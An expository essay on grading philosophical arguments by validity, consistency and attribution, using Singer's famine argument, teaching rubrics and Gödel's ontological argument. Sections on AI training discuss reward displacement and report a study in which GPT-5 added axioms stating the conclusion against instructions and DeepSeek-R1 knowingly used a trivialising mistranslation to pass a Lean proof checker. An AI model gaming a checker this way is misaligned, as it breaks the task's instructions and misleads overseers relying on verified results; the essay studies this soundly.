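# Grading philosophical arguments by their checkable parts: validity, consistency and attribution versus premise plausibility

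## What can and cannot be checked in a philosophical argument

In logic, an argument is a set of statements in which some (the premises) are given as reasons for another (the conclusion). "Every lie is wrong, and flattery is lying, so flattery is wrong" has two premises and a conclusion. Teachers, journal referees and, lately, language models have to judge how good such arguments are, which depends on several properties. Readers who disagree about flattery can still settle whether the argument has some of these properties, but not others.

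An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though both premises are false. A sound argument is valid and also has only true premises. For example, in some US states no felons may vote, and some professional athletes in those states are felons, so some professional athletes there may not vote. An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. During John Paul II's lifetime, it was true that all popes live at the Vatican, that he lived there, and that he was a pope, but the conclusion that he was a pope doesn't follow from the other two statements, because people who aren't popes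 can live at the Vatican too.

A set of claims is consistent if they can all be true together. The claims "no lie is ever permissible" and "some lies are permissible" are therefore inconsistent. A premise is plausible to the degree that an informed reader finds it credible on reflection. Most readers, for example, will grant that pain is bad for whoever feels it. An argument's significance is how much it would matter to the question if it succeeded. A sound argument that Kant disliked beer would have no significance for whether his ethical theory is correct.

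Sophistry is argument that wins approval without giving good reason for its conclusion, and its author can be honest. The argument "Laws need a lawgiver, and nature has laws, so nature has a lawgiver" has persuaded sincere people, although "law" means a statute in the first premise and a regularity in the second. Giving the word one meaning throughout makes the inference valid but moves the fault into a premise, since it is far from obvious either that nature has statutes or that regularities need an author.

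### Singer on famine relief

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) shows that an argument can have some of these properties without the others. Peter Singer wrote it while people were dying in East Bengal for lack of food, shelter and medical care. He assumes, without arguing for it, that suffering and death from such causes are bad. He adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer holds that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help changes the obligation. He argues that people in rich countries can prevent deaths by giving to relief funds, and that the new clothes or car they would give up are not of comparable moral importance. He concludes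 that they ought to give and that those who don't are doing wrong, though most people would call them merely ungenerous.

A reader who thinks Singer badly mistaken about morality and one who thinks him right can work together on whether his conclusion follows from his premises. Singer also treats this question separately. "My conclusion follows from the principle," he writes, and he thinks the conclusion must stand unless someone rejects the principle or finds a flaw in the arguments.

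The check can catch an error because Singer states the principle in a strong and a moderate version. Under the strong version, we must prevent bad things unless we would sacrifice something comparably important. This seems to require giving until giving more would cause the giver as much suffering as it would relieve. Under the moderate version, we may stop when we would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. Singer concedes that the moderate version may not require us to give as much, since impoverishing one's own family might count as a significant loss. An essay that quoted the moderate version but drew the strong version's conclusion would have a gap that readers could see whether or not they agreed with Singer.

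Singer also identifies a faulty inference in an argument against his view. The argument is that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees; there is no reason why I should give more than others like me; so I have no obligation to give more than £5. Singer accepts both premises, but the first is about what would happen if everyone gave, while the conclusion drops that condition, and in fact not everyone gives. One could accept this correction and still think that the affluent owe nothing.

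A reader can also check whether Singer said what people report. In the original article, he writes that the principle requires us "only to prevent what is bad, and not to promote what is good". A copy on a university website omits the "not", so the sentence appears to require promoting what is good as well, which is a far heavier duty. The copy also gives the wrong issue number for the journal. Anyone with the original can quickly find both slips, but the copy is labelled a "revised edition", so a careful checker would also want to know whether Singer ever revised that sentence.

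These checks don't settle whether the principle itself is true. Singer calls the moderate version "surely undeniable", but he also warns that its uncontroversial appearance is deceptive, because acting on it would fundamentally change our lives and society. A reader who thinks that we owe more to those near us, or that people may spend their earnings as they like, will reject it. The drowning child example may or may not persuade that reader, and the two sides have not agreed on any further test.

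### What "checkable" means

A component of an argument's quality is checkable if a procedure can settle it to the satisfaction of people who disagree about the conclusion. Components that can't be checked this way may still have right answers. Singer's principle, for example, may still be true or false. MIT's *The Pink Guide to Taking Philosophy Classes* lists the idea that philosophical questions have no correct answers among its "myths", because anyone who says so about a given question has to argue for it.

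Checkability comes in degrees. Validity is easiest to check when an argument is written in an artificial logical language, because a program can then go through the proof line by line. Arguments in English are harder to check because their sentences can be ambiguous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries", which may mean that they are calling on dignitaries or that they are dignitaries on a visit. If visiting dignitaries is always boring, it follows that the King and Queen are doing something boring, but only on the first reading.

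Jim Pryor's *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper* discusses this argument: a fetus is a person; it is wrong to kill a person; therefore, it is wrong to kill a fetus. In some senses of "person", the first premise is obvious but the second is controversial, while in others the second is more plausible but the first is quite unclear. The argument is valid as long as "person" has the same sense throughout, so checking validity can't settle which sense to use, and the choice of sense determines which premise is in dispute.

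The components below run roughly from the most checkable to the least.

| Component | What checks it | What judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of quotations | Word-by-word comparison with the original | Which edition counts; whether a cut changes the sense |
| Validity | A proof, which a program can verify; or, against validity, a possible case with true premises and a false conclusion | How to turn prose into premises; which unstated premises to supply |
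| Consistency | A derivation of a contradiction; or a possible case in which every claim is true | Whether a word means the same thing in both places |
| Non-circularity (the premises don't already assume the conclusion) | A search for the conclusion among the premises | Whether a reworded premise says the same thing as the conclusion |
| Accuracy of reported views | Passages that support or contradict the report | How to read an unclear author fairly |
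| Factual premises, such as "aid reaches the refugees" | Records, measurements, expert testimony | Whether the evidence is good enough and fits the case |
| Plausibility of moral and conceptual premises | No agreed procedure; people trade examples and counterexamples | Nearly all of it |
| Significance | No agreed procedure | Nearly all of it |

An argument can pass every check in the upper rows and still be worthless. The toaster argument, for example, is valid and consistent, doesn't assume its conclusion, and contains no misquotations.

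### How teachers separate the parts

Philosophy teachers have long marked these components separately, often with a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a text. Maralee Harrell's *Paper Grading Rubric*, from Carnegie Mellon University, includes a row for how well a student evaluates somebody else's argument. A student who tests the argument against standards such as validity and soundness, and looks for informal fallacies, earns "Good", or "Excellent" if the student also suggests how to improve the argument. A student who checks only whether the premises or the conclusion are true gets "Needs Improvement", and one who goes by whether they agree gets "Unacceptable".

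The rubric in *Grading According to a Rubric* (Harrell, 2005) has one row for the premises of the student's own argument, which must be at least plausible, and another for how well they support the thesis. Other rows cover how accurately the student summarizes texts and how interesting the thesis is, and a thesis can lose marks for being "not really worth writing about". In the paper's sample marking grid, premises and support carry 15 points each out of 100, and accuracy about texts carries 5. An invalid argument can still earn the top mark for support if its premises make the thesis likely.

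The University of Arizona's *Standards for Grading Philosophy Papers*, which Elizabeth Anderson developed, treat the more checkable qualities as a minimum. A paper earns a B for consistent arguments, a grasp of the readings, no serious misunderstandings and replies to significant objections. A higher grade requires the beginnings of "an original, striking, or powerful idea", or unusual depth, and there is no procedure for detecting either.

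A student in William Rapaport's course on the philosophy of computer science at the University at Buffalo complained that the marking scheme required students to say whether they agreed with each premise, when the task was only to evaluate the argument. Rapaport replied that evaluation includes judging both validity and soundness. A student can judge validity without agreeing with any premise, by saying whether the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. To judge soundness, the student has to say whether the premises are true, and why.

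His grading rubrics treat validity and the truth of premises differently. In the first assignment, a dean argues that computer science is not a science because science studies natural phenomena and computer science studies computers and related phenomena. The University at Buffalo's *Position Paper #1 Grading Rubric* (2010) gives full marks for validity only to students who say that the argument is invalid as written and supply the missing premise, that computers are not natural phenomena. The rubric has no required answer on the stated premises. It "doesn't matter" whether students agree with them, as long as they say whether they agree and give clear, pertinent reasons. *Position Paper #3 Grading Rubric* (Rapaport, 2010) marks the two tasks under separate headings, with 9 of the 30 points for the validity of arguments and 21 for the truth values of statements.

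Those 21 points measure whether the student took a position and defended it clearly, not whether the student is right about the premises. Two graders can agree on that much more easily, but a clear and pertinent reason can still be a bad one. The student who complained partly saw this and called the rubric "all syntax and no semantics". Rapaport granted that he too cared more about content than mechanics, and compared his requirements to the feather that Dumbo the elephant holds until he finds that he can fly without it. The comparison seems fair for students who are trying to learn philosophy, but it is less reassuring when a program is being graded, because training pushes the program towards whatever earns points.

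### Why the question presses on AI

Developers train language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots and other systems, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader, which may be a person, another model or an ordinary program, gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, as long as the results can be scored.

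Automatic verification works best where an answer is right or wrong and a program can determine which. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the examples of comparing a mathematical answer with the known result and running a code patch against its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains that allow such verification: mathematics, code, games, formal logic by proof checking, and factual questions by database lookup. The last two apply to small parts of philosophy. A proof checker can verify an inference once someone has formalised it, and a lookup can verify a quotation. A lookup cannot verify Singer's principle, because philosophers have no agreed answer key to check it against.

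A developer can train a model to argue well about ethics by having a judge score whole arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model that wrote eight answers to each prompt in the role of a philosophical scholar, then acted as its own judge and compared them in pairs. Its overall preference served as the reward. The results of such training depend on how well the judge assesses arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which tested models as judges of philosophical arguments, describes a case in which the model reached the wrong verdict without much thought, and calls it fairly typical. Showing models a few worked examples prevented some of these failures but not others. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models that developers optimise for open-ended writing in general without a reliable verifier tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

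The other approach is to reward only what a procedure can verify. Its advantage is that persuasive wording doesn't affect a proof checker's result. *ArgGYM* (2026) partly takes this approach, using argument tasks in symbolic form that a program marks exactly. In one training run with one model, training on these tasks improved results on some natural-language reasoning tests but not on others.

But a reward must also be reliable enough that optimising it "improves the real task", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. A correct final answer is most of what people want in mathematics, but validity is only a small part of what they want in philosophy, as the toaster example shows. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a rough analogy from ordinary chat. After training on the same varied set of web questions, a model trained with a verifier scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of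 open-ended answers, while one trained with a learned scoring model scored 47.8. So training with the verifier did not automatically bring the qualities it ignored up to the same level. This does not show that those qualities got worse, and the result may not carry over from chat to philosophy.

A worse outcome would be displacement, in which faults move from the components that a grader checks and rewards into those that it doesn't. A language model that loses points whenever its conclusion doesn't follow can learn to reason better, but it can also add whatever premise the inference needs, which makes almost any argument valid. Rapaport teaches his students to supply missing premises too, but his next step is to evaluate the supplied premise, and a reward for validity alone omits that step. The question is whether rewarding only the checkable parts of an argument makes sophistry rarer or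 displaces it into the premises. There appear to be no direct experiments on philosophical writing yet, so most of the evidence has to come by analogy from other kinds of training.

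## Writing the argument out as premises and a conclusion

Validity is a relation between premises and a conclusion, so a grader must identify both before checking it. Philosophers seldom list them. Singer's article mixes its main argument with aid figures, replies to objections and remarks about other philosophers, so the grader has to rewrite the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. The grader then checks this reconstruction, and the result applies to the article only if the reconstruction matches the article's argument.

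### From prose to a numbered list

Writing out an argument starts with its conclusion, because the conclusion determines what counts as a premise. Singer offers several possible conclusions: that people in affluent countries can't justify how they react to famine, that our whole moral conceptual scheme needs to change, and that we ought to give money away instead of buying clothes we don't need for warmth. The claim about clothes is the narrowest, so it is the easiest to test. It is unclear whether some texts have a conclusion. In *A New Approach to Charity*, the philosopher Trudy Govier discusses a newspaper column about the boycott of the 1984 Olympics. The column contains no words like "therefore", and the columnist may be arguing that the boycott was worth the sacrifice or may only be asserting it.

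Next, the grader lists the author's stated premises, which can require choosing between versions of the same one. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* has a summary above the article that gives the strong version of the principle as Singer's core argument. But Singer says in the article that he needs to assert only the moderate version, so a reconstruction can use that one. A first attempt might look like this.

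Version A:

- A1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
- A2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
- A3. By giving the money we spend on clothes we don't need for warmth to famine relief, we would prevent someone from starving.
- Conclusion. We ought to give that money to famine relief instead of buying the clothes.

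A1 departs slightly from Singer's text by adding the word "very". His opening assumption is only that such suffering and death are "bad", while the moderate principle covers only what is "very bad". A grader who copied both sentences exactly would create a gap in the argument that few readers would hold against Singer.

Version A is still invalid, because all three premises could be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose someone needs a new suit for job interviews and will stay out of work without it. The suit isn't for warmth, and the money it costs would save someone from starving. A2 doesn't require this person to give up the suit, because losing the chance of a job is a morally significant sacrifice.

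The third step is to supply what is missing. The quickest repair is to add a bridging premise, a premise that makes an invalid argument valid.

Version B:

- B1, B2 and B3. The same as A1, A2 and A3.
- B4. If B1, B2 and B3 are true, then we ought to give that money to famine relief instead of buying the clothes.
- Conclusion. We ought to give that money to famine relief instead of buying the clothes.

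Version B is valid. The interview suit is now a counterexample to B4 rather than evidence of a gap in the reasoning, and the objection is just as strong as before.

Singer's article contains a better repair, the claim that we would sacrifice nothing significant by continuing to wear our old clothes. With that claim in place of B4, a reader knows to argue about how much the clothes matter. A strict checker would still object that the principle requires us to prevent the death, while the conclusion requires us to give money. There may be other ways to prevent the death, such as demanding more aid from governments, which Singer himself mentions.

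The grader also has to give each repeated term one meaning throughout. "Morally significant" could cover anything that matters at all, but then the pleasure of a new coat is significant and Singer's claim about clothes is false. Restricting the term to weighty things makes that claim easier to accept but the principle more demanding, since we would have to give up everything that isn't weighty.

Version B is easy to translate into logical notation. If p, q and r stand for its first three premises and s for its conclusion, B4 is (p ∧ q ∧ r) → s, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". A program can then confirm that s follows from the premises without any information about what the letters stand for.

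The version with Singer's own sentence takes more work, because the inference depends on what is inside the premises. One could write the principle as "for every action a and event e, if we can do a, and a would prevent e, and e is very bad, and a sacrifices nothing morally significant, then we ought to do a." This wording lets the argument conclude that we ought to give money, not just that we ought to prevent a death. A program would accept the proof, even though the principle also implies that if either of two donations would prevent the same death, we ought to make both, which Singer never claimed.

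### Why validity is cheap

Any argument, not only Singer's, can be made valid by adding the premise "if all the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". It is then impossible for every premise to be true and the conclusion false. Gibbons and Kingsbury (2024), in *Implicit premises*, use the example that fish can't ride bicycles, so the moon isn't made of green cheese. They make it valid by adding the premise that if fish can't ride bicycles, then the moon isn't made of green cheese. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier describes a second method, adding the conclusion itself as a premise, which also makes the argument valid but begs the question.

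Govier criticises deductivism, the view that all good arguments are valid, and the habit of adding premises to an argument until it becomes valid. She points out that if graders always do this, every reconstructed argument has equally good logic, and the arguments differ only in their premises. Every writer would then get the same validity score. If writers have to supply the extra premise themselves, they can get full marks for validity by adding one sentence.

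Writing down the missing premise can still be very useful, because that premise is often where the argument goes wrong. Gibbons and Kingsbury consider the argument that sleeping beside a baby is risky for the baby, so no one should do it. This sounds reasonable until they supply the missing premise, that no one should do anything with a baby that carries a risk, which would also rule out taking a baby in a car. To help find such premises, they note that a valid argument about what ought to happen needs at least one premise about what ought to happen. If all the stated premises are descriptions, the grader knows to look for a missing premise of that kind.

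The premise about babies is easy to test because it is general. Judging B4, which is not general, just means judging the original inference again. In *Inference Claims*, Hitchcock (2017) argues that a premise supplied to make an argument formally valid should be a covering generalisation, a general claim that the inference is one instance of. A grader who enforced this would reject B4 and ask for a premise that critics could test on other cases.

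But a generalisation can attribute to the author a claim they didn't make. Govier gives the example of Garrett Hardin, who asked his readers to imagine sterilising a woman after her twentieth child. He assumed that this wouldn't shock them, and then lowered the number until it was small enough to control population. One premise that would justify this step is that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. That premise is easier to attack than what Hardin wrote, and he may never have believed it.

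It is also hard to say when to stop adding premises. Govier recalls Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a Tortoise accepts A, B, and that if A and B are true then Z is true, but won't accept Z until Achilles writes down a further premise saying that all of this implies Z. Once he has written it, the Tortoise can ask for another, so at some point someone has to draw the conclusion without adding a premise.

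Finally, some writers never meant their arguments to be valid. Govier thinks this is true of many arguments by analogy. She thinks that if someone else adds a premise to make such an argument valid, and the premise turns out to be false, we learn nothing about the original. Validity checks can also miss what supports the premises. The drowning child is the best-known part of Singer's article and gives many readers their main reason to accept his principle, but it isn't in Version A or Version B.

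### Charity and faithfulness

One text allows many reconstructions, so graders need a way to choose between them. The usual advice is the principle of charity, which tells readers to look for the best interpretation of an argument. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier quotes Michael Scriven's classic statement of it. Scriven thinks charity is fair to the author and also saves effort, because an author can easily reword a badly interpreted argument to escape the criticism.

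Govier distinguishes strong charity from moderate charity. Under strong charity, the reader makes the argument as rational as possible, even against evidence that the author reasoned badly. Under moderate charity, the reader chooses the most plausible argument only when the context, the wording and the other evidence support several interpretations equally. She prefers moderate charity, arguing that strong charity can hide real carelessness and risks presenting other people as agreeing with us when they don't.

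A strongly charitable reconstruction removes a simple mistake that a faithful one would keep. In an example on a website of the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, someone reasons that if they aren't thirsty, their food wasn't salted, and that since they are thirsty, their food was salted. This is invalid, because other things cause thirst. A further premise about salt and thirst would make the argument valid, but the speaker probably had no such premise in mind and just made a mistake.

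Under *Grading Information*, a list of marking codes from a logic course at Middlebury College, a student loses one point if the reconstructed argument isn't valid, another if a statement could be more plausible and so more charitable to the author, and a third if the reconstruction could be more faithful to the original text. Treating an intermediate conclusion as a premise counts as unfaithful. The instructor also took off three points for each passage the student failed to quote. Having the quotation at hand makes it much easier for a marker to check faithfulness.

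Version A would lose the point for validity under these codes. Version B would keep it, but a marker who compares the reconstruction with the text could take a point for faithfulness, because Singer gives a specific reason where Version B has only the bridging premise B4. The codes have no rule for reconstructing an argument that is invalid in the original, and a faithful reconstruction of one would lose the point for validity.

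Govier raises a related problem for moderate charity. A grader may have to choose between a version of an argument with good reasoning but unacceptable premises and one with acceptable premises but poor reasoning. The choice may not matter much for a single overall mark, but if validity and premises have separate marks, it determines which one goes down. Two graders who agree about everything wrong with the argument could then record different scores.

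Charity can also help sophistry. The columnist on the Olympics wrote that existing nuclear weapons "will not disappear". A charitable reader takes this to mean that they won't disappear in the foreseeable future, which is plausible. Govier worries that other readers will accept the sentence because that reading is plausible, but come away believing that the weapons will never disappear, a claim the column does little to support. A grader who silently corrects the sentence gives the columnist credit for a more careful claim than the one those readers took away.

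### Whether language models can find the premises

Grading many essays this way would take a lot of skilled labour, so it matters whether language models can do the reconstruction. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models. A language model first extracted arguments from *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and rewrote them as explicit premises and conclusions. A reviewer then rejected about a third of these, for example because the paraphrase was unfaithful or the premises didn't justify the conclusion. The tested models were given either the premises and asked for the conclusion (forward questions) or the conclusion and asked for the premises (backward questions).

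Another language model, the judge, was used to match the model's claims against the reference list. Precision is the fraction of the model's claims that match something on the list, and recall is the fraction of the list that those claims cover. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. For example, if the list has three premises and a model outputs six, including all three, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is about 0.67.

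In the first round, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. They were somewhat better at finding premises than conclusions, and naming the theory or providing the whole article barely helped. Kierans and colleagues read the written reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that the format was responsible for much of the poor performance. Models often offered several conclusions when the reference had only one.

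They then gave the models the number of premises in each argument's reference list. On backward questions, Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score rose from 0.510 to 0.662, and three other models gained between 0.14 and 0.18. Nothing else had changed, so a large part of the original shortfall came from missing information about how finely the test's creators had divided the argument.

An example from the study shows how arbitrary that division can be. The conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value, and the reference list has three premises. Roughly, they are:

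1. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure and no pain, even at the cost of losing touch with reality.
2. It isn't irrational to refuse it.
3. Refusing is rational because things like friendship and knowledge are intrinsically valuable apart from the pleasure they produce.

The first two premises together entail the conclusion, or nearly do, and so does the third on its own. A philosopher could therefore reasonably give the argument two premises and put the third in a separate argument for the second premise. A model that did so would have perfect precision but a recall of two thirds, for an F1 score of 0.8. The prompt that gives the number of premises states that the argument "relies on exactly 3 premises", but that number describes one reconstruction of it.

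The scoring has a similar problem with conclusions. One reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. Models often split this into one claim about deception and another about promises. The judge then matched neither half and gave a score of 0, though the two halves together are equivalent to the original.

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. A single model generated all the reference arguments, and one person reviewed them. The judge agreed only moderately with human marks (a kappa of about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). No human experts took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. When the team removed the source passage from forward questions, scores barely fell and often rose, which suggests that the models already knew these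 famous arguments and may do worse on an essay that nobody has discussed before.

The study shows that comparing a reconstruction with a single "right" list of premises is a poor way to grade it. It doesn't show how well models reconstruct arguments. A better test would accept any list that is faithful to the text and supports the conclusion. The grader would then need to judge faithfulness directly, without an answer key.

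### What a proof shows when one model writes the axioms

Translating an argument into logical notation makes the same difficulty worse, because the program that checks the proof can't check whether the translation matches the original text. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) studies whether models exploit this in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A model reads some premises in English, writes them as axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), writes the conclusion as a theorem and tries to prove it. The model could cheat by adding a convenient axiom, much like B4, and Lean would still accept a proof that used it.

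The researchers gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, each with English premises and a conclusion to prove, refute or declare uncertain. In the one-stage design, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In some runs it chose its own answer. In others, the researchers told it which answer to prove, let it report failure, and sometimes hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote only the axioms and theorem. It then received these again with the English text and was told to write the proof without changing the axioms or theorem.

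No program can measure faithfulness directly, so the researchers looked for three warning signs: a proof of a wrong answer; proofs of both a conclusion and its negation from what should have been the same premises; and, in the two-stage design, any change to the axioms or theorem between stages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the suspicious cases. It also reviewed a sample of correct answers, because a bad translation can still produce a right answer.

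They found little sign of cheating in the one-stage design. When the models were free to choose, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct, and they often said "uncertain" instead of forcing a proof. The judge classified the translation as faithful in 95 of this design's 124 wrong answers. The hint seemed to make unfaithful translations more common. About 35% of the wrong answers came from unfaithful translations with the hint, compared with 16% without it, though these were only 17 and 12 cases.

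The two-stage design produced more trouble because GPT-5 often added axioms in the second step, despite the instruction not to. The researchers set aside two cases with faulty problems and classified the other 105. In 59 of them, the new axiom stated the conclusion. In 17 it added common-sense knowledge that wasn't in the premises, in 13 it added something with no basis, and in 12 it made the axioms contradict each other, which allows a proof of anything. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after its earlier attempts at a proof had failed.

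DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed anything in the second step, and its errors were in the original translation. In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The argument needs a rule connecting success in a place with success at an event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't finish the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would "make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. It got the right answer, Lean accepted the proof, and the judge didn't catch the mistranslation.

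The missing rule also needs scrutiny, because Tokyo has hosted the summer Olympics twice and success there doesn't by itself settle which Games the premise is about. A good reconstruction would state the rule as an explicit premise, which would make the argument valid and let readers question the rule.

Separating the two steps made GPT-5's additions easy to find, because an ordinary program could compare the axioms before and after, but it didn't help catch errors in the first step. Kim and colleagues also say that the design may have caused some of the unfaithfulness, since a model that detected a bad translation during the second step wasn't allowed to go back and fix it. They checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found that it had missed six subtle errors and raised some false alarms. Cheating was rare in the one-stage design, but the researchers prompted those models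 without training them on the checker's verdicts, and such training could change that behaviour.

When one model chooses the axioms and writes the proof, a successful check shows that the theorem follows from those axioms, but not that the axioms match the text or are true. If someone else wrote the text, a grader can compare the axioms with it and may catch an extra premise like B4. But a writer model that is trained on its own essays can put B4 in the essay. The translation is then faithful and the proof is correct, but a reader still has no reason to believe B4.

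## Checking validity, consistency and circularity

Once a grader has the premises and conclusion in a list, testing for validity is the same job as testing for consistency. An argument is valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion can't all be true together. So the grader adds the denial to the premises, then looks either for a contradiction or for a situation in which every sentence on the list is true. Take this argument:

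- Everyone who lies deserves blame.
- Nobody in the village lies.
- Conclusion. Nobody in the village deserves blame.

The conclusion is false if somebody in the village deserves blame. Imagine that the only person in the world is Ann, who lives in the village, never lies, and deserves blame for being cruel to her dog. Both premises are true (the first because there are no liars to serve as counterexamples), but the conclusion is false. Such a situation, called a countermodel, shows that the argument is invalid. Even readers who see nothing wrong with cruelty to dogs can accept this countermodel, because it only has to be possible.

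Suppose the author changes the first premise to "Only liars deserve blame". A countermodel would now need a villager who deserves blame. That villager would have to be a liar under the new premise, but the second premise rules out lying villagers. No countermodel exists, so the argument is valid. Ann's case is now an objection to the first premise rather than to the argument's validity.

Inconsistent premises make any argument valid. If the premises can't all be true together, they can't all be true while the conclusion is false, whatever the conclusion is. A grader who rewards validity therefore has to check separately that the premises are consistent, by looking for a situation in which they are all true.

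### What a program can decide

A program can always finish this search for arguments in propositional logic, where letters stand for whole sentences, because it can try every combination of true and false. Version B of Singer's argument has four letters, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Only one makes the first three premises true and the conclusion false, but it also makes the bridging premise B4 false, so there is no countermodel. Propositional logic is decidable, which means that some procedure gives the right answer for every argument in finite time. The search can still take a long time, because each new letter doubles the number of combinations.

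First-order logic adds "all", "some" and relations between things. If a first-order argument is valid, a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually reach one. If the argument is invalid, the program may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no program can avoid this for every argument. Searching for countermodels at the same time helps, but some countermodels are infinite. For example:

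- Every event has an earlier event.
- If one event is earlier than a second, and the second is earlier than a third, then the first is earlier than the third.
- Conclusion. Some event is earlier than itself.

This is invalid, since the past could go back forever, but it has no finite countermodel. With finitely many events, stepping back from each event to an earlier one must eventually return to an event already visited, and the second premise then makes that event earlier than itself. A program that looks for a countermodel with one event, then two, then three will never find one. A person sees the infinite countermodel at once, and someone could write a program that handles this case, but no program handles every case like it.

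Some philosophical arguments make claims about all properties, which takes higher-order logic, where the limits on checking validity are stricter. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) explain in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that under the standard interpretation, no program can even list all the valid formulas. Provers (programs that search for proofs) use a more permissive interpretation, and anything they prove also holds under the standard one.

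A proof therefore settles whether an argument is valid, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is invalid. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, gave six provers 294 theorems from the argument described below, all of which already had proofs. With sixty seconds for each attempt, together they proved 232. A grader who took "no proof within a minute" to mean "invalid" would have rejected about a fifth of these correct results. One prover proved 213 theorems instead of 101 when it used its developers' collection of settings rather than a single mode. None of the provers proved any of the 45 statements that the original study had refuted or left open.

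### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument is an attempt to prove that God exists from the concept of God alone. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on one for decades. In 1970 he asked fellow logician Dana Scott to preserve some notes on it in confidence. Scott discussed a slightly different version in a seminar, and news of the argument spread. A manuscript dated 1970 later turned up among Gödel's papers.

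The argument uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, in which a claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world, or way things could have been. One property necessarily implies another if, in every possible world, everything with the first has the second. Gödel leaves the word "positive" undefined, but the positive properties are roughly those a perfect being should have. His main axioms and definitions are:

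- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- A positive property is necessarily positive.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property of that thing.
- A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.
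- Necessary existence is positive.

These are inconsistent. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, nobody noticed until 2013, when the prover Leo-II derived a contradiction automatically. Understanding its output took them a long time, and they had to rebuild the derivation in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. In the form that Benzmüller and Scott give, anyone can follow it:

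1. Nothing can be different from itself. So the property of being different from itself necessarily implies every property, because nothing could ever have it and lack the other property.
2. By Gödel's definition, being different from itself is therefore an essence of everything.
3. If a thing had necessary existence, there would have to be something with each of its essences, including this one. That is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence.
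4. Since nothing can have it, necessary existence also implies every property, including being different from itself. Necessary existence is positive, so being different from itself is positive.
5. Being different from itself implies being identical to itself, so that is positive too. But each is the negation of the other, and only one of them can be positive.

The mistake is in the definition of essence, which doesn't require a thing to have its own essence. Scott's version adds this requirement, which he found natural, but he didn't know that it removed a contradiction. Some of Gödel's earlier notes also contain it, and nobody knows whether he left it out in 1970 on purpose. The philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that an impossible property would count as an essence of everything, and that this had undesirable consequences, but he didn't point out the contradiction between the axioms,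 which the prover found.

Benzmüller and Scott used Nitpick, a program that searches for models, to show that the repaired axioms are consistent. It found a model with one possible world containing one God-like being. The axioms therefore don't contradict each other, but this isn't evidence that they are true of our world.

The repair alone didn't make the argument valid, because Gödel also needs to show that a God-like being is possible. One of his axioms says that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, and a footnote extends it to "any number of summands". The possibility of a God-like being can be proved with either the extended axiom or Scott's replacement for it, that being God-like is itself positive. In outline, the proof first shows that something could have any given positive property, since an impossible property would imply its own negation. So a God-like being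 is possible. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being, and such a being has necessary existence, so if there is one, there must be one. To get from "possible" to "necessary", the proof also uses the modal principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible. Without that principle, Nitpick finds a countermodel with two worlds, so the argument's validity depends on which modal logic the grader assumes. Benzmüller and Scott consider the principle rather uncontroversial.

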